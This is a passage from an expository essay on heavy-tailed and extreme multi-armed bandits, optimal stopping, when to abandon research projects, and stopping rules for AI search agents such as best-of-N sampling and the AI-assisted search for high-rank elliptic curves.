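When the variance is finite, this is of order (log n)/Δ, and no algorithm can do better in general, even if all rewards lie between 0 and 1. An infinite variance makes the problem harder. For any algorithm that does reasonably well on every problem of this kind, there are two arms on which its regret eventually reaches at least 0.4 Δ^(−1/ε) log n. For a gap of 0.1, the factor Δ^(−1/ε) is 10 at ε = 1, 100 at ε = 0.5 and 10 billion at ε = 0.1.

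This factor comes from jackpots that the learner hasn't seen yet. With u = 1, a jackpot of probability p can be worth at most p^(−1/(1+ε)), so it adds at most p^(ε/(1+ε)) to the mean. To rule out a jackpot that would add Δ, the learner needs about 1/p = Δ^(−(1+ε)/ε) draws. If the arm is worse, each of those draws adds Δ to the regret, for a total of Δ^(−1/ε).

These bounds apply when the arms stay fixed as n grows. Bubeck and colleagues show that if the arms are instead the hardest ones for each n, regret is at least 0.01 K^(ε/(1+ε)) n^(1/(1+ε)), and that the robust rule comes within a logarithmic factor of this bound. As ε falls to 0, the exponent of n rises to 1, so in the worst case the learner does hardly better than one that never learns.

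### When the learner doesn't know the tail

The margin depends on ε and u, which describe events that the learner rarely sees. Genalti and Metelli (2026), in *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, work out how much regret increases when the learner doesn't know ε and u. The table gives the exponent of n in the worst-case regret, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| ε | Learner knows ε and u | Learner knows only ε | Learner knows neither |
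| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

An algorithm can improve on the last column at a smaller ε only by doing worse than 0.67 at ε = 1.

A learner that doesn't know u, the bound on a moment of the rewards, has no limit on how large a rare reward could be. Giving up quickly on arms that look bad greatly reduces regret if they are bad, but greatly increases it if one of them occasionally yields a very large reward. Genalti and Metelli prove that improving worst-case regret beyond a certain point makes regret on easier problems grow faster.

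Their algorithm draws from the arms in rotation for a fixed number of rounds, compares the arms' medians-of-means, and then commits permanently to the arm with the highest one. With two arms and a million rounds, it explores for about 13,300 rounds, regardless of the rewards. For any fixed ε above 0, its regret eventually becomes small relative to n. But no algorithm can guarantee this by a given round for every ε at once, because the number of rounds needed grows without limit as ε approaches 0.

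A learner can avoid this penalty by making another assumption about the rewards. Earlier algorithms assumed either that the best arm's extreme results are losses on balance, or that every arm is symmetric around its mean. Pareto rewards satisfy neither assumption. In *Visible Tails*, Do and Nguyen (2026) propose a condition that allows them.

Imagine deleting some of the best arm's possible rewards, with total probability p. In about 1/p draws, the deleted rewards will often not have appeared, and the learner sees only the rest. The condition limits the mean hidden in the deleted rewards to a fixed multiple, a, of

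√(p × variance of the remaining rewards).

This is roughly the standard error of an average of 1/p draws. The learner can then use the spread of the observed rewards to gauge how much might still be hidden.

If the largest rewards are deleted from a Pareto arm with α between 1 and 2, then as p falls, the hidden mean and this standard error shrink at the same rate. The ratio of the hidden mean to the standard error approaches √(α(2 − α))/(α − 1), which is 1.7 at α = 1.5 and 10 at α = 1.1. Arm B in the earlier example fails the condition at p = 1/500 because, without the jackpot, its rewards are all zero and have no spread.

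The condition has to hold only for p up to some limit q. A learner who sets q below 1/500 can handle arm B, but the exploration needed grows like 1/q. Given a and q, Do and Nguyen's algorithm keeps regret to a multiple of log n whenever every arm has a finite mean, even if no higher moment is finite. They also prove that no algorithm lacking a and q can achieve logarithmic regret on every problem with a visible best arm.

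### Infinite means and quantiles

If the best arm has a tail index α of 1 or less, its mean μ* is infinite, and so is the regret from a single draw of any arm with a finite mean. If two arms have infinite means, the gap between those means is undefined. For any arm with an infinite mean, the truncated mean and median-of-means estimators have no finite value to estimate.

*Breaking the Moments Condition Barrier* (2021) instead uses a mean of medians, which averages the medians of blocks of rewards. This can work because medians have thinner tails than single draws. The median of three Pareto draws is large only if at least two of the draws are large, so its tail index is 2α, twice the index α of a single draw. When α = 0.8, the median of three has a finite mean even though the mean of a single draw is infinite. However, the average of these medians describes the middle of the distribution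 and gives little information about its largest payoffs.

Another approach defines the best arm by a quantile, such as the median or the level that only one reward in a thousand exceeds, and measures regret as the shortfall in that quantile. Every distribution has quantiles, and a heavy tail does not make the median hard to estimate. For a Pareto arm with α = 0.5 and median 4, the sample median of 1,000 draws falls between 3.5 and 4.6 about 95% of the time.

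*Quantile Multi-Armed Bandits with 1-bit Feedback* (2025) recommends low quantiles for limiting risk and high ones for finding top performers. The choice of quantile can reverse the ranking of two arms. The Pareto arm above has a median of 4, while an arm that pays 100 times a Pareto draw with α = 1 has a median of 200. But one reward in a thousand exceeds a million on the first arm and only 100,000 on the second. As with the median in single-source search, the learner has to decide in advance which part of the distribution matters.

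### Extreme bandits

A searcher who will keep only the best find cares about the largest reward rather than the total. Some researchers call this problem the max k-armed bandit. *Extreme bandits* (Carpentier and Valko, 2014) defines extreme regret for it as the expected largest reward from n draws of the best single arm, minus the learner's expected largest reward.

The best arm then depends on n. The next table compares an exponential arm with mean 10 and a Pareto arm with α = 1.5 and mean 3.

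| Number of draws | Expected largest reward, exponential | Expected largest reward, Pareto |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 29 | 13 |
| 100 | 52 | 58 |
| 1,000 | 75 | 268 |
| 1 million | 144 | 26,800 |

Carpentier and Valko assume that each arm's chance of exceeding x is close to Cx^(−α) for large x. The difference is at most a constant times x^(−α(1+β)), where a larger β means the tail approaches a power law faster. Their algorithm, ExtremeHunter, estimates α and C for every arm, uses them to calculate an optimistic estimate of the largest of n draws, and draws from the arm with the highest estimate.

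The algorithm needs n and a lower bound b on β as inputs. Carpentier and Valko cite a proof that the learner cannot determine β from the data. They show that extreme regret, as a share of the best arm's expected largest reward, shrinks at least as fast as n^(−b/((b+1)α)). With α = 1.5 and b = 1, the bound on this share falls like n^(−1/3). The largest reward grows like n^(2/3), so the bound on the absolute shortfall grows like n^(1/3). A heavier tail makes the relative bound tighter because the best arm stands out more.

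Later methods rely less on the exact shape of the tail. *Extreme Bandits using Robust Statistics* (Bhatt, Li and Samorodnitsky, 2021) introduces Max-Median, which compares high order statistics. Suppose the least-drawn arm has 20 draws and another has 1,000. The algorithm compares the largest reward from the first with the fiftieth largest from the second, because about one in 20 draws from each arm reaches the value used for that arm. It usually draws from the arm with the highest value, and occasionally picks one at random. In simulations with 5,000 draws from power-law arms, Max-Median had similar extreme regret to ExtremeHunter and drew from the best arm more often. With normal rewards, ExtremeHunter drew from the best arm less than 3% of the time.

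Comparing arms by their largest rewards works poorly. With two Pareto arms, one with α = 1.5 and the other with α = 2, the lighter-tailed arm still has the larger maximum about 10% of the time after 1,000 draws from each, and about 1% of the time after a million. Baudry, Russac and Kaufmann (2022), in *Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits*, split each arm's draws into batches and compare a quantile of the batch maxima. With 40 batches of 25 draws, comparing the medians of the maxima picks the wrong arm about 0.1% of the time.

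An infinite mean makes extreme regret undefined as well, because the expected maximum of any number of draws is then infinite. Carpentier and Valko therefore require α above 1 for every arm, and Bhatt and colleagues assume finite means. Max-Median can still identify the arm with the heaviest tail when α is 1 or less, because it uses only the order of the rewards. Taking logarithms turns Pareto rewards into exponential ones without changing their order, and Bhatt and colleagues prove that with exponential tails the best arm always has the highest index after some point.

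### An impossibility result

In *No Regret Bound for Extreme Bandits*, Nishihara, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2015) ask what a learner can guarantee without assuming anything about the tail. They apply the question to choosing settings for a machine-learning model, where the aim is to minimize an error between 0 and 1. They measure regret as the number of draws the learner needs to match the best single arm, divided by the number that arm needs.

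For every algorithm, there are K arms on which this ratio keeps returning to K or nearly K, however long the search lasts. Drawing from the arms in rotation guarantees a ratio of at most K, since KT rounds give every arm T draws. So no algorithm can improve on rotation in the worst case.

Nishihara and colleagues' construction uses a series of increasingly large rewards, each much rarer than the last, and assigns each one to an arm at random. An arm that produced the best reward in a thousand draws is then no more likely than the others to produce the best in a billion. Carpentier and Valko avoid this problem by assuming that each arm's tail follows a power law, which lets the learner predict very rare rewards from moderately rare ones. Nishihara and colleagues show that some such assumption is necessary, but they don't show that real sources behave like their construction.

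### Where to search and when to quit

Most of these algorithms choose which arm to draw from next but not when to stop. ExtremeHunter takes the number of draws as an input, and Max-Median continues until the user stops it. *Put CASH on Bandits* (2025), which applies the max k-armed bandit to automated machine learning, likewise bounds the number of draws from worse arms up to a given time. Low regret isn't a reason to continue either, because regret compares the learner only with the best available arm and is zero for every algorithm if all the arms are worthless.

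The upper-confidence rule would never quit for good, even if we subtracted a cost from each reward and added quitting as an arm whose reward is always zero. The log t in the rule's margin keeps growing, so the learner returns to every abandoned arm, though less and less often.

*The Max K-Armed Bandit* (David and Shimkin, 2015) gives a stopping rule for finding a single large reward. The learner stops once it is likely enough that the best reward found so far is within a chosen distance of the maximum. The rule requires that the maximum be finite and that the learner know a lower limit on each arm's chance of coming that close to its own maximum. With one arm and a chance of at least 1% per draw, 299 draws are enough for 95% confidence. Pareto-distributed rewards have no maximum, so the rule does not apply to them.

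In fixed-confidence best-arm identification, the learner also decides when to stop. It must name the arm with the highest mean, with an error probability of at most δ, using as few draws as possible. Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, solve this problem for families of distributions with a single unknown parameter. Their Track-and-Stop algorithm estimates the best proportion of draws for each arm, samples accordingly, and stops when the evidence for the leading arm is strong enough.

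If one arm is a safe alternative with a known payoff, the learner can use this procedure to decide when to give up on an uncertain source. However, Agrawal, Juneja and Glynn (2019) prove in *Optimal δ-Correct Best-Arm Selection for General Distributions* that when rewards have no upper limit, the expected number of draws from every arm except the best is infinite unless the learner can restrict the possible distributions further. This is true even if the learner knows that all the tails are thin.

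The unseen jackpot is again the reason. Adding a one-in-a-million chance of a billion raises an arm's mean by 1,000, but a learner would need about a million draws to notice. Making the jackpot rarer and larger can hide it for any number of draws. Any finite run of poor results is almost as likely from an arm with a sufficiently rare jackpot as from the same arm without one, so a learner who may wrongly abandon a good arm at most 5% of the time can also abandon a bad one at most 5% of the time.

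A known bound on a moment solves the problem. If the second moment is at most 100, a one-in-a-million event can add at most 0.01 to the mean. Agrawal and colleagues give an algorithm for this case whose expected number of draws approaches the theoretical minimum as δ falls to zero. The algorithm also works with a known bound on the expectation of a function that grows only slightly faster than |X|, such as |X| log |X|, so the variance may be infinite.

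A learner that compares arms by their quantiles can stop without any bound on the moments, because a very rare jackpot barely changes a quantile. *Quantile Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) eliminates arms one by one until only the arm with the highest quantile remains. *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to A/B-testing and best-arm identification* (Howard and Ramdas, 2019) samples until the lower confidence limit for the leading arm's quantile exceeds the upper limits for the others, with a small tolerance for near ties. Both methods can stop even when α is 1 or less.

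After 3,000 draws from a single source without a find above 10,000, a searcher can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than one draw in a thousand exceeds that level. But a Pareto source with α = 1, which has an infinite mean, exceeds it only once in ten thousand draws on average, so 3,000 draws would contain no such find about three times in four.

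## When to abandon a project that may never succeed

A searcher who draws repeatedly from a source sees the value of each draw. Someone working on a single hard problem may learn only that it is not solved yet, and has to decide how long to continue without success before giving up.

Suppose that success pays v and ends the project, that work costs c per period, and that quitting pays nothing. The hazard rate is the chance of success in the next unit of time, given no success so far. A little more work is worth its cost if

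hazard rate × v > c.

If the hazard rate only falls, the searcher should quit as soon as this condition fails, because it will never hold again. If the size of the prize is unknown until the project succeeds, v is its mean.

### When only feasibility is in doubt

Suppose that the project is feasible with probability p, and that a feasible project succeeds at a known rate λ. A feasible project goes t periods without success with probability e^(−λt), and an impossible one always does. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the project is feasible after t periods of failure is

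p e^(−λt) / (p e^(−λt) + 1 − p).

The hazard rate is λ times this probability. The searcher should therefore quit when the probability falls to c/(λv), which happens at

t* = (1/λ) ln[p(λv − c) / ((1 − p)c)].

With p = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and c = 1, a searcher seeking a prize of 1,000 should quit after 24 periods, when the probability that the project is feasible has fallen from 10% to 1%. For a prize of a million, the searcher should quit after 93 periods, when that probability is one in 100,000. Every tenfold increase in the prize adds just 23 periods, because each period of failure reduces the odds of feasibility by the same proportion.

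### When the success rate is unknown

Now suppose that the project is certainly feasible, but the searcher doesn't know how fast it will succeed. Let the rate have a gamma(a, b) prior, the same family used earlier for an unknown tail index. The mean rate is a/b at the start, and after t periods of failure it is

a/(b + t).

This is the hazard rate. The prior acts like a record of a successes in b earlier periods, to which the searcher adds t periods with none. Setting the hazard rate equal to c/v gives the stopping time:

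t* = av/c − b.

The stopping time now grows in proportion to the prize, apart from the constant b. With a = 0.1 and b = 10, the hazard rate starts at 1%, as in the previous example. But the searcher should work for 90 periods if the prize is 1,000, and for 99,990 if it is a million.

The two rules differ because failure in the first case suggests that the project is impossible, and the evidence for this builds up exponentially. In the second case, failure suggests only that the project is slow, and a slow project is still worth pursuing if the prize is large enough.

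Under the second rule, the chance of no success in t periods is (b/(b + t))^a. For large t, this falls in proportion to t^(-a), so the waiting time is heavy-tailed with tail index a. Success is certain eventually, but the expected wait is infinite when a is 1 or less.

### Why the prior matters more than the prize

A larger prize lowers the hazard rate at which the searcher should quit. The prior determines how long the hazard rate takes to fall that far. The next table uses c = 1 and compares four priors that all start with a hazard rate of 1%.

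| Belief at the start | Quit after, if v = 1,000 | Quit after, if v = 1 million | Chance of success by then, if v = 1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% chance of being feasible, known rate of 0.1 | 24 | 93 | 10% |
| 10% chance of being feasible, gamma(1, 10) rate | 23 | 1,044 | 9.9% |
| Certainly feasible, gamma(0.1, 10) rate | 90 | 99,990 | 60% |
| Certainly feasible, gamma(1, 100) rate | 900 | 999,900 | 99.99% |

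In the top row, making the prize a thousand times larger adds 69 periods of work. With the prize fixed at a million, changing the prior changes the stopping time by a factor of more than 10,000. The second row combines both kinds of doubt, and its stopping time grows roughly with the square root of the prize.

Early failures do little to distinguish these priors. Under all four, the probability of twenty periods without success is between 83% and 93%, so a searcher at that point still has to rely on prior judgement about whether the problem is impossible or just slow to solve.

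In the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Owen Cotton-Barratt considers what that judgement should be when people know almost nothing about how hard a problem is. One example is building an economical fusion reactor. He defines a problem's difficulty as the amount of resources needed to solve it. Someone with no idea of the scale of the difficulty should use a prior that favours no scale, which leads to a Pareto distribution. After z units of resources have failed, the chance that one more unit succeeds is then α/z, which is the gamma rule's hazard rate without the constant b.

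Cotton-Barratt prefers a prior that treats every doubling of the difficulty as equally likely, up to some limit y. The hazard rate is then

1/(z ln(y/z)).

If the difficulty has an upper limit y, the chance that the next unit of spending succeeds also falls at first, but it rises again once spending passes about 37% of y, because the solution must lie in the range that remains. A searcher who is sure of the limit can therefore have more reason to continue late in the project than in the middle. This makes confidence in the limit dangerous, because a searcher who has set it too low will become most hopeful just before reaching it.

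*Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) applies hazard rates of this kind to research funding. Suppose z is total spending to date, the marginal chance of success is k/z, having the solution a year earlier is worth B, and money earns interest at rate i. Then z should be kB/i. With k = 1/15 and interest of 3%, total spending should be about twice the yearly benefit. As in the gamma rule, the right amount of effort is proportional to the prize.

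Cotton-Barratt concludes that how hard a problem seems usually matters less than the size of the benefit, because estimates of difficulty affect the result through the logarithm of y/z. The conclusion depends on the assumption that the hazard rate falls roughly like 1/z, which is why it appears to contradict the table. Cotton-Barratt makes exceptions for problems that are probably impossible and for those that nobody could solve soon. The top row of the table is an exception of the first kind, and many speculative projects belong there.

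### When the mean prize is infinite

If the mean prize is infinite, the searcher never quits under both rules. But as in repeated search, every plan to quit after some fixed time has an infinite expected payoff, so there is no best stopping time. When the project may be impossible, never quitting is much worse than any of these plans, since with p = 0.1, nine in ten searchers would work forever and find nothing.

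A cap on the prize restores a finite stopping time, but how much the cap matters depends on the prior. Suppose the prize is 100 times a Pareto draw.

| Tail index of the prize | Prior | Quit after, with a cap of 100 million | Quit after, with a cap of 100 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α = 1 | 10% feasible, known rate of 0.1 | 28 | 32 |
| α = 1 | Feasible, gamma(0.1, 10) rate | 138 | 207 |
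| α = 0.5 | 10% feasible, known rate of 0.1 | 77 | 112 |
| α = 0.5 | Feasible, gamma(0.1, 10) rate | 19,980 | 632,000 |

If the searcher knows the project's success rate, raising the cap on the prize a thousandfold adds only four periods of search. The searcher needs some cap but can be very wrong about it, because evidence that the project is impossible soon outweighs the difference in the prize. The cap matters much more when the searcher draws repeatedly from a source with α = 1, since the reservation value is then close to the cap, whatever the cap is. It also matters when the success rate is unknown and α = 0.5, where it almost entirely determines when to abandon the project.

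### When the alternative is a new project

We have so far assumed that quitting has no payoff. But most researchers who drop a project start another, so continuing also means giving up whatever the next project would have brought. In *When to Abandon a Research Project and Search for a New One*, McCardle, Tsetlin and Winkler (2018) model a researcher who can either continue the current project or look for another. They calculate the value the researcher gives up by continuing within the model, instead of assuming a figure for it.

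They find that the researcher should quit sooner when new projects arrive faster or feasible projects succeed faster. The researcher should persist longer when the project has a higher initial chance of success, or when hopeless projects visibly fail faster, since a project that hasn't failed is then more promising. A higher discount rate is also a reason to persist longer, because it most reduces the value of rewards that are further away, such as those of a project not yet found.

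*When to Abandon an Unresolved Project*, a summary for managers from INSEAD Knowledge, reports that the best time to stop hardly depends on a project's chance of success, as long as that chance is below about 50%. To estimate that time, a researcher mainly needs to know how quickly new projects turn up and how quickly successful ones succeed.

A simplified version without discounting shows why. Suppose that finding a project takes 1/μ periods on average, and that the researcher works on each for at most T periods before looking for the next. To succeed as often as possible, the researcher should quit when the current project's hazard rate falls to the long-run average number of successes per period. Working this out gives

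e^(λT) − 1 − λT = λ/(μ(1 − p)).

With λ and μ both equal to 0.1, the best T is 11.5 periods if 1% of projects are feasible, 12 if 10% are, and 15 if 50% are. A lower feasible share, p, makes both the current project and the next one less promising, and the two effects on T nearly cancel. T changes much only when p is high, reaching 26 periods when p is 90%.

The prize doesn't appear in the formula because, if every project offers the same distribution of prizes, larger prizes raise the value of leaving as much as the value of staying. The cost of work also cancels out if searching for a project costs as much per period as working on one. A researcher who aims to succeed as often as possible can therefore use the formula even if the mean prize is infinite.

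The limit is much lower than in the earlier result. A researcher with p = 0.1 and a prize of a million should give up after 93 periods without success if no other project is available, but after only 12 if finding an equally good project takes ten periods, and after 4.4 if it takes one.

A project with an unusually large prize still deserves more time. Suppose one project would pay a thousand times the usual amount, but its feasibility and rate of success are ordinary. The first stopping rule applies, with c equal to what the researcher would otherwise earn per period from ordinary projects. The researcher should then abandon the project after 81 periods instead of 12. The enormous value of success therefore justifies extra persistence only if the alternatives lack similar value.

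### When failure raises hope elsewhere

A project often has many possible approaches, and failure with one can make the others more promising. In *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, Benkert and Letina (2025) use the discovery of how malaria spreads as an example. Alphonse Laveran found the parasite in 1880, and researchers then had to work out whether soil, water or an animal carried it. Ruling out soil made water and mosquitoes more likely, as long as the available methods could detect the parasite.

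In one model, approaches lie on a line from 0 to 1, ordered from cheapest to most expensive, and their cost rises without limit towards the end. Exactly one approach works with probability p, and otherwise none does. In each period the searcher chooses how many to examine. If the searcher has examined a share l without success, the probability that a solution exists falls from p to p(1 − l)/(1 − pl), but the chance of success per unit of unexamined approaches rises from p to p/(1 − pl). For example, if p = 0.5 and half the approaches have failed, the probability that a solution exists has fallen from 50% to 33%, but each remaining approach is a third more likely to work than it was at the start.

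Benkert and Letina prove that if searching is worthwhile at all, it should continue until it succeeds. If some period were the last, the searcher would examine approaches until the next one was just not worth trying. But after these failed, that next approach would be more likely to work and so would be worth trying. Because there may be no solution, the search can last forever, even though the prize is finite.

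This endless search can cost little. Take p = 0.5, a prize of 10, and a cost of 1/(1 − j) per unit of approaches at position j. A searcher who treats every period as the last examines 80% of the approaches in the first period, 8% in the second, 0.8% in the third, and so on. The search never covers more than 89% of the approaches or costs more than 2.2 in total. But if keeping the project open also cost as little as 0.01 per period, the searcher should stop after the second period. The result depends on the searcher being able to reduce effort almost to nothing without closing the project.

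Knowing that a solution exists strengthens the case for continuing. In the first stopping rule, it means p = 1, so t* is infinite if the work was worth starting. *Rediscovery* (Banchio and Malladi, 2025) studies a searcher in this position, such as a company trying to reproduce a competitor's invention. Similar designs have similar quality, so a bad result rules out similar designs and narrows down where the good one must be. The searcher plans for the worst case and, after each bad result, raises the quality required to stop. Without the guarantee that a good design exists, a bad result can be a reason to give up.

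*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a solver who knows neither whether each approach is valid or flawed nor how difficult the problem is. Valid approaches succeed faster if the problem is easy. The solver pays a fixed cost to think of each new approach. If the difficulty is known, approaches are independent and the Gittins index applies. The solver then gives each approach the same amount of effort and never returns to an abandoned one.

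If the problem's difficulty is unknown, the solver should return to old approaches. When a second approach also fails, the problem seems harder, and the first failure becomes weaker evidence that the first approach was flawed. In one of Wu's examples, the solver works on the first approach until time 1.06 and on the second until 2.12, then divides effort between the two until 2.25 before looking for a third. The more approaches have failed, the more effort the solver should put into each one before looking for another.

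The solver may eventually stop looking for new approaches if a hard problem is unsolvable, but never stops if a hard problem can still be solved. In that case, enough failure convinces the solver that all the existing approaches are flawed, and failure with a flawed approach is no evidence of how hard the problem is. The probability that the problem is hard therefore returns to its initial value, at which a new approach was worth looking for.

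If a hard problem may be impossible, however, each exhausted approach is lasting evidence that it is. Suppose half of problems are impossible and three quarters of approaches to the solvable ones are valid. After the solver exhausts one approach without success, the probability that the problem is impossible is 80%. After three, it is 98%, and at some point the solver should stop looking for new ideas. As with the two stopping rules for a single project, the important distinction is between a very hard problem and an impossible one.

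### The dispute over an alarm clock

According to Benkert and Letina, McCardle and colleagues observe that people often search for longer than seems optimal, and suggest setting an "alarm clock" to end the work on time. Benkert and Letina think an alarm clock may be short-sighted. An outsider who sees only a long series of failures may miss what the researcher has learned from them, or that the researcher has already cut back. They recommend paying attention to how intensively people are searching, as well as whether they are still searching.

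The two models address different questions. In McCardle and colleagues' model, the researcher could look for other projects, so staying with one has an opportunity cost. There is no such cost in Benkert and Letina's model, because a searcher who stops gets nothing. Their searcher also reduces effort voluntarily, which someone who proposes an alarm clock doubts people will do.

Even within the model, an alarm clock need not do much harm. In the example with a prize of 10, ending the search after the first period loses about 4% of its expected value, and ending it after the second loses less than 0.1%. An alarm does substantial harm if it rings before the promising approaches that take little effort have been tried, but a later one mainly cuts off a long period of minor effort.

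Wu's results suggest setting a limit on each approach instead of on the whole project. An entrepreneur who keeps only part of the reward from success spends too long on each approach and tries new ones too rarely, compared with what would be best for the entrepreneur and investor together. Such a limit could correct this without ending the project, but it should rise as approaches fail and still allow the entrepreneur to return to an old one.

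### How people quit in practice

Evidence on quitting is scarce because most records cover only projects that succeeded. Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino (2018), in *Learning When to Quit*, found an exception at the Internet Engineering Task Force, a voluntary organization that develops technical standards for the internet. Its archives contain every version of every proposal, including the proposals their authors abandoned. A proposal becomes a standard only if the members reach a rough consensus.

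Of 16,091 proposals, 24% led to a publication. Authors never revised almost 40% of proposals, but once a proposal reached its fifth version, the chance of their abandoning it at any given version was below 10%. People seem to quit easily at the start and then become reluctant to quit.

Ganglmair and colleagues explain the pattern with a model much like the first stopping rule. A team initially believes with probability p that its idea can win consensus. If it can, it does so with probability b at each revision. The team knows when it has reached consensus and then keeps improving the proposal until it is ready to publish. The cost of revising varies from one revision to the next, so teams with the same beliefs quit at different times.

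An idea has an estimated 59% chance of being good at the outset, and a good idea has an estimated 17% chance of reaching consensus at each revision. A team without consensus should therefore think its idea has a 36% chance of being good after five revisions and an 18% chance after ten. Abandonment still becomes rarer over time, because a growing share of the remaining teams already have consensus and the estimated effort of a revision falls as a proposal matures. The low rate of late quitting is therefore not evidence that teams cling to failing ideas.

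The model assumes that authors update their beliefs correctly, so its estimates don't show that they do. The estimates also depend on the model's other assumptions, and b ranges from 10% to 35% across the main specifications. Proposals from the organization's working groups have higher estimates of both p and b, possibly because their authors get more feedback. By the main estimate, only 31% of good ideas reach publication, so faster feedback matters a great deal. Authors abandon the rest, which can be the right decision when they can't yet tell a good idea from a bad one.

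Ganglmair and colleagues also use the model to compare prizes for publication with subsidies for revision. A subsidy with the same total cost leads to more research output than a prize, but part of it pays for work on bad ideas and excessive polishing. A prize motivates a team less as the team grows pessimistic, because the prize's expected value falls with the team's estimate of its chance of success. Once the researchers' own costs are counted, small prizes do better than subsidies.

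They also find that overconfidence loses more value than pessimism. A team that overestimates p keeps revising a bad idea, while a pessimistic team still captures much of the value because good ideas tend to succeed early. This ranking may not hold for long shots. In the earlier example with a prize of 1,000 and a true p of 10%, a searcher who believes p is 50% works for 46 periods instead of 24 and loses 17% of the project's expected value. One who believes p is 2% quits after 7 periods and loses 36%, and one who believes p is 1% never starts.

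## Stopping rules for AI search agents

Software already makes many of these stopping decisions. A program can sample many answers to the same question from a language model and keep the best one. Another can test a series of designs, each of which requires a long simulation or training run. AI agents, which are language models that take actions and receive the results, spend hours or days searching for proofs, record-breaking examples and faster code. All of these programs need a rule for when to stop, and most have only a score for each find, not its real value.

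### Sampling answers from a language model

The usual method is best-of-N sampling. A language model writes N answers, a second model (the reward model) scores them, and the program returns the answer with the highest score. The user fixes N in advance, so an easy question gets as many answers as a hard one.

Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat each answer as a box in Weitzman's problem. All the boxes are alike, so if the distribution of scores is known, the program should stop at the first score above V*. But the distribution varies between questions, so the program has to estimate it while sampling. Their algorithm computes an upper confidence limit for V* and stops once the best score exceeds that limit. It therefore tends to continue when it has sampled few answers.

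The method needs an assumption about the tail. Kalayci and colleagues point out that no rule can come close to the best one for every possible distribution, and they derive a guarantee for exponential scores. If those scores have mean μ, then V* = μ ln(μ/c), so a confidence limit for μ gives one for V*.

The practical version also caps the payoff. It converts each score into an estimated chance that a user would accept the answer, and counts every answer at or above the model's own 99th percentile as 1. An answer one unit below that level on the reward model's scale counts as 0.54. If each answer costs 0.001, the program should continue at least until its best answer counts as 0.9, because below that point a 1% chance of reaching 1 is worth more than the cost of another answer.

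Kalayci and colleagues tested the method on 1,600 combinations of question, language model and reward model, with 960 answers for each. For demanding quality targets, it needed 15–35% fewer answers than best-of-N sampling with a fixed N. They measured quality by the reward model's own score, so the answers may not really have been as good. *BEACON* (2025) applies a Bayesian stopping rule to the same problem.

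### Tuning expensive designs

Vinci and Lidar's 2016 paper *Optimally Stopped Optimization* uses the results of earlier runs to set the threshold for when to stop rerunning a randomized algorithm. They warn that solutions too rare to appear in those runs can have a large effect on the threshold, much like unseen jackpots in bandit problems.

Bayesian optimization is used when each test takes a lot of time, computing power or money, as in choosing the settings for training a classifier. It predicts the result of each untested option, usually with a normal distribution, and updates the predictions after each test. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (2024) gives each untested option the index of a closed box in Weitzman's problem and tests the option with the best index.

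*Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2025) adds the matching stopping rule, under which the program stops when no untested design has an expected improvement greater than the cost of testing it. For instance, if the prediction for a design is centred on the best result so far and has a standard deviation of 2, its expected improvement is 0.8, and the program should test it if the test costs less than that.

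The rule is not always optimal, because similar designs have similar results and one test can reveal that a group of them is promising. Xie and colleagues prove only that the rule does at least as well on average as stopping after the first test. Many of the alternatives didn't meet this standard in their experiments because they ignored the cost of testing. The new rule usually matched or beat the alternatives. Its predictions are normally distributed, which guarantees that the expected improvement is finite, so it doesn't address heavy tails.

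### A search with no known limit

Mathematicians have spent decades looking for elliptic curves of high rank. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank counts the independent families of solutions in which x and y are both fractions. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit.

Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and the next record, 29, came only in 2024. In August 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, and Ava Howell, a systems engineer, announced curves of rank at least 30 and 31. According to Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*, they found both within a few days, using an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude and a fairly simple prompt. People using AI have since found thousands more curves at those levels. They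 have found three of rank at least 32 among roughly 10¹⁹ curves.

The expected payoff can be finite even if rank is unbounded. Judging very roughly from the counts, each further rank is a thousand times rarer. If that pattern continued forever, the expected payoff of one more curve would be infinite only if each new record were worth at least a thousand times as much as the last. Otherwise an ordinary reservation value exists. On the same assumption, finding a curve of rank 33 would require searching about 300 times as many curves as people have searched so far.

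The thousandfold figure is a guess, because the curves come from several sources and the searchers choose where to look. If no curve of rank 33 exists, the search will never succeed, and no number of failures can prove that none exists. When to quit therefore depends on the searcher's prior, as with any project that may be very slow or impossible.

New methods may matter more than longer searches. All the new curves come from a technique that Elkies introduced in 2006, which obtains promising curves by slicing a particular geometric surface. Since August, the amateur number theorist Samuel Li has found several other surfaces that work similarly well, so a searcher can abandon one surface and continue on another. Lewis Combes, who helped find one of the three record curves, had half-expected new records every week after the first AI results. They didn't come, which suggests to him that nobody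 has a method for reaching arbitrarily high ranks.

Checking a record is much easier than finding one. The web page *Rank ≥ 32* lists 32 independent points on one of the new curves, and anyone can verify them. The program can therefore determine exactly what it has found, which is unusual.

### When the agent sees a score instead of the payoff

A reward model's score combines the real quality of an answer with an error. Sampling more answers produces better answers but also more extreme errors. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out which effect dominates when real quality has an upper limit and the errors are independent of quality.

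Suppose that half of all answers are right. A right answer scores 1 plus an error, and a wrong answer scores 0 plus an error. An answer that scores s is then either right with an error of s − 1 or wrong with an error of s, so the odds that it is right are

(probability density of an error of s − 1) / (probability density of an error of s).

The next table gives the resulting probability for three error distributions of scale 1. The Laplace distribution has exponential tails on both sides.

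| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student t error, tail index 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | Practically 100% | 73% | 51% |

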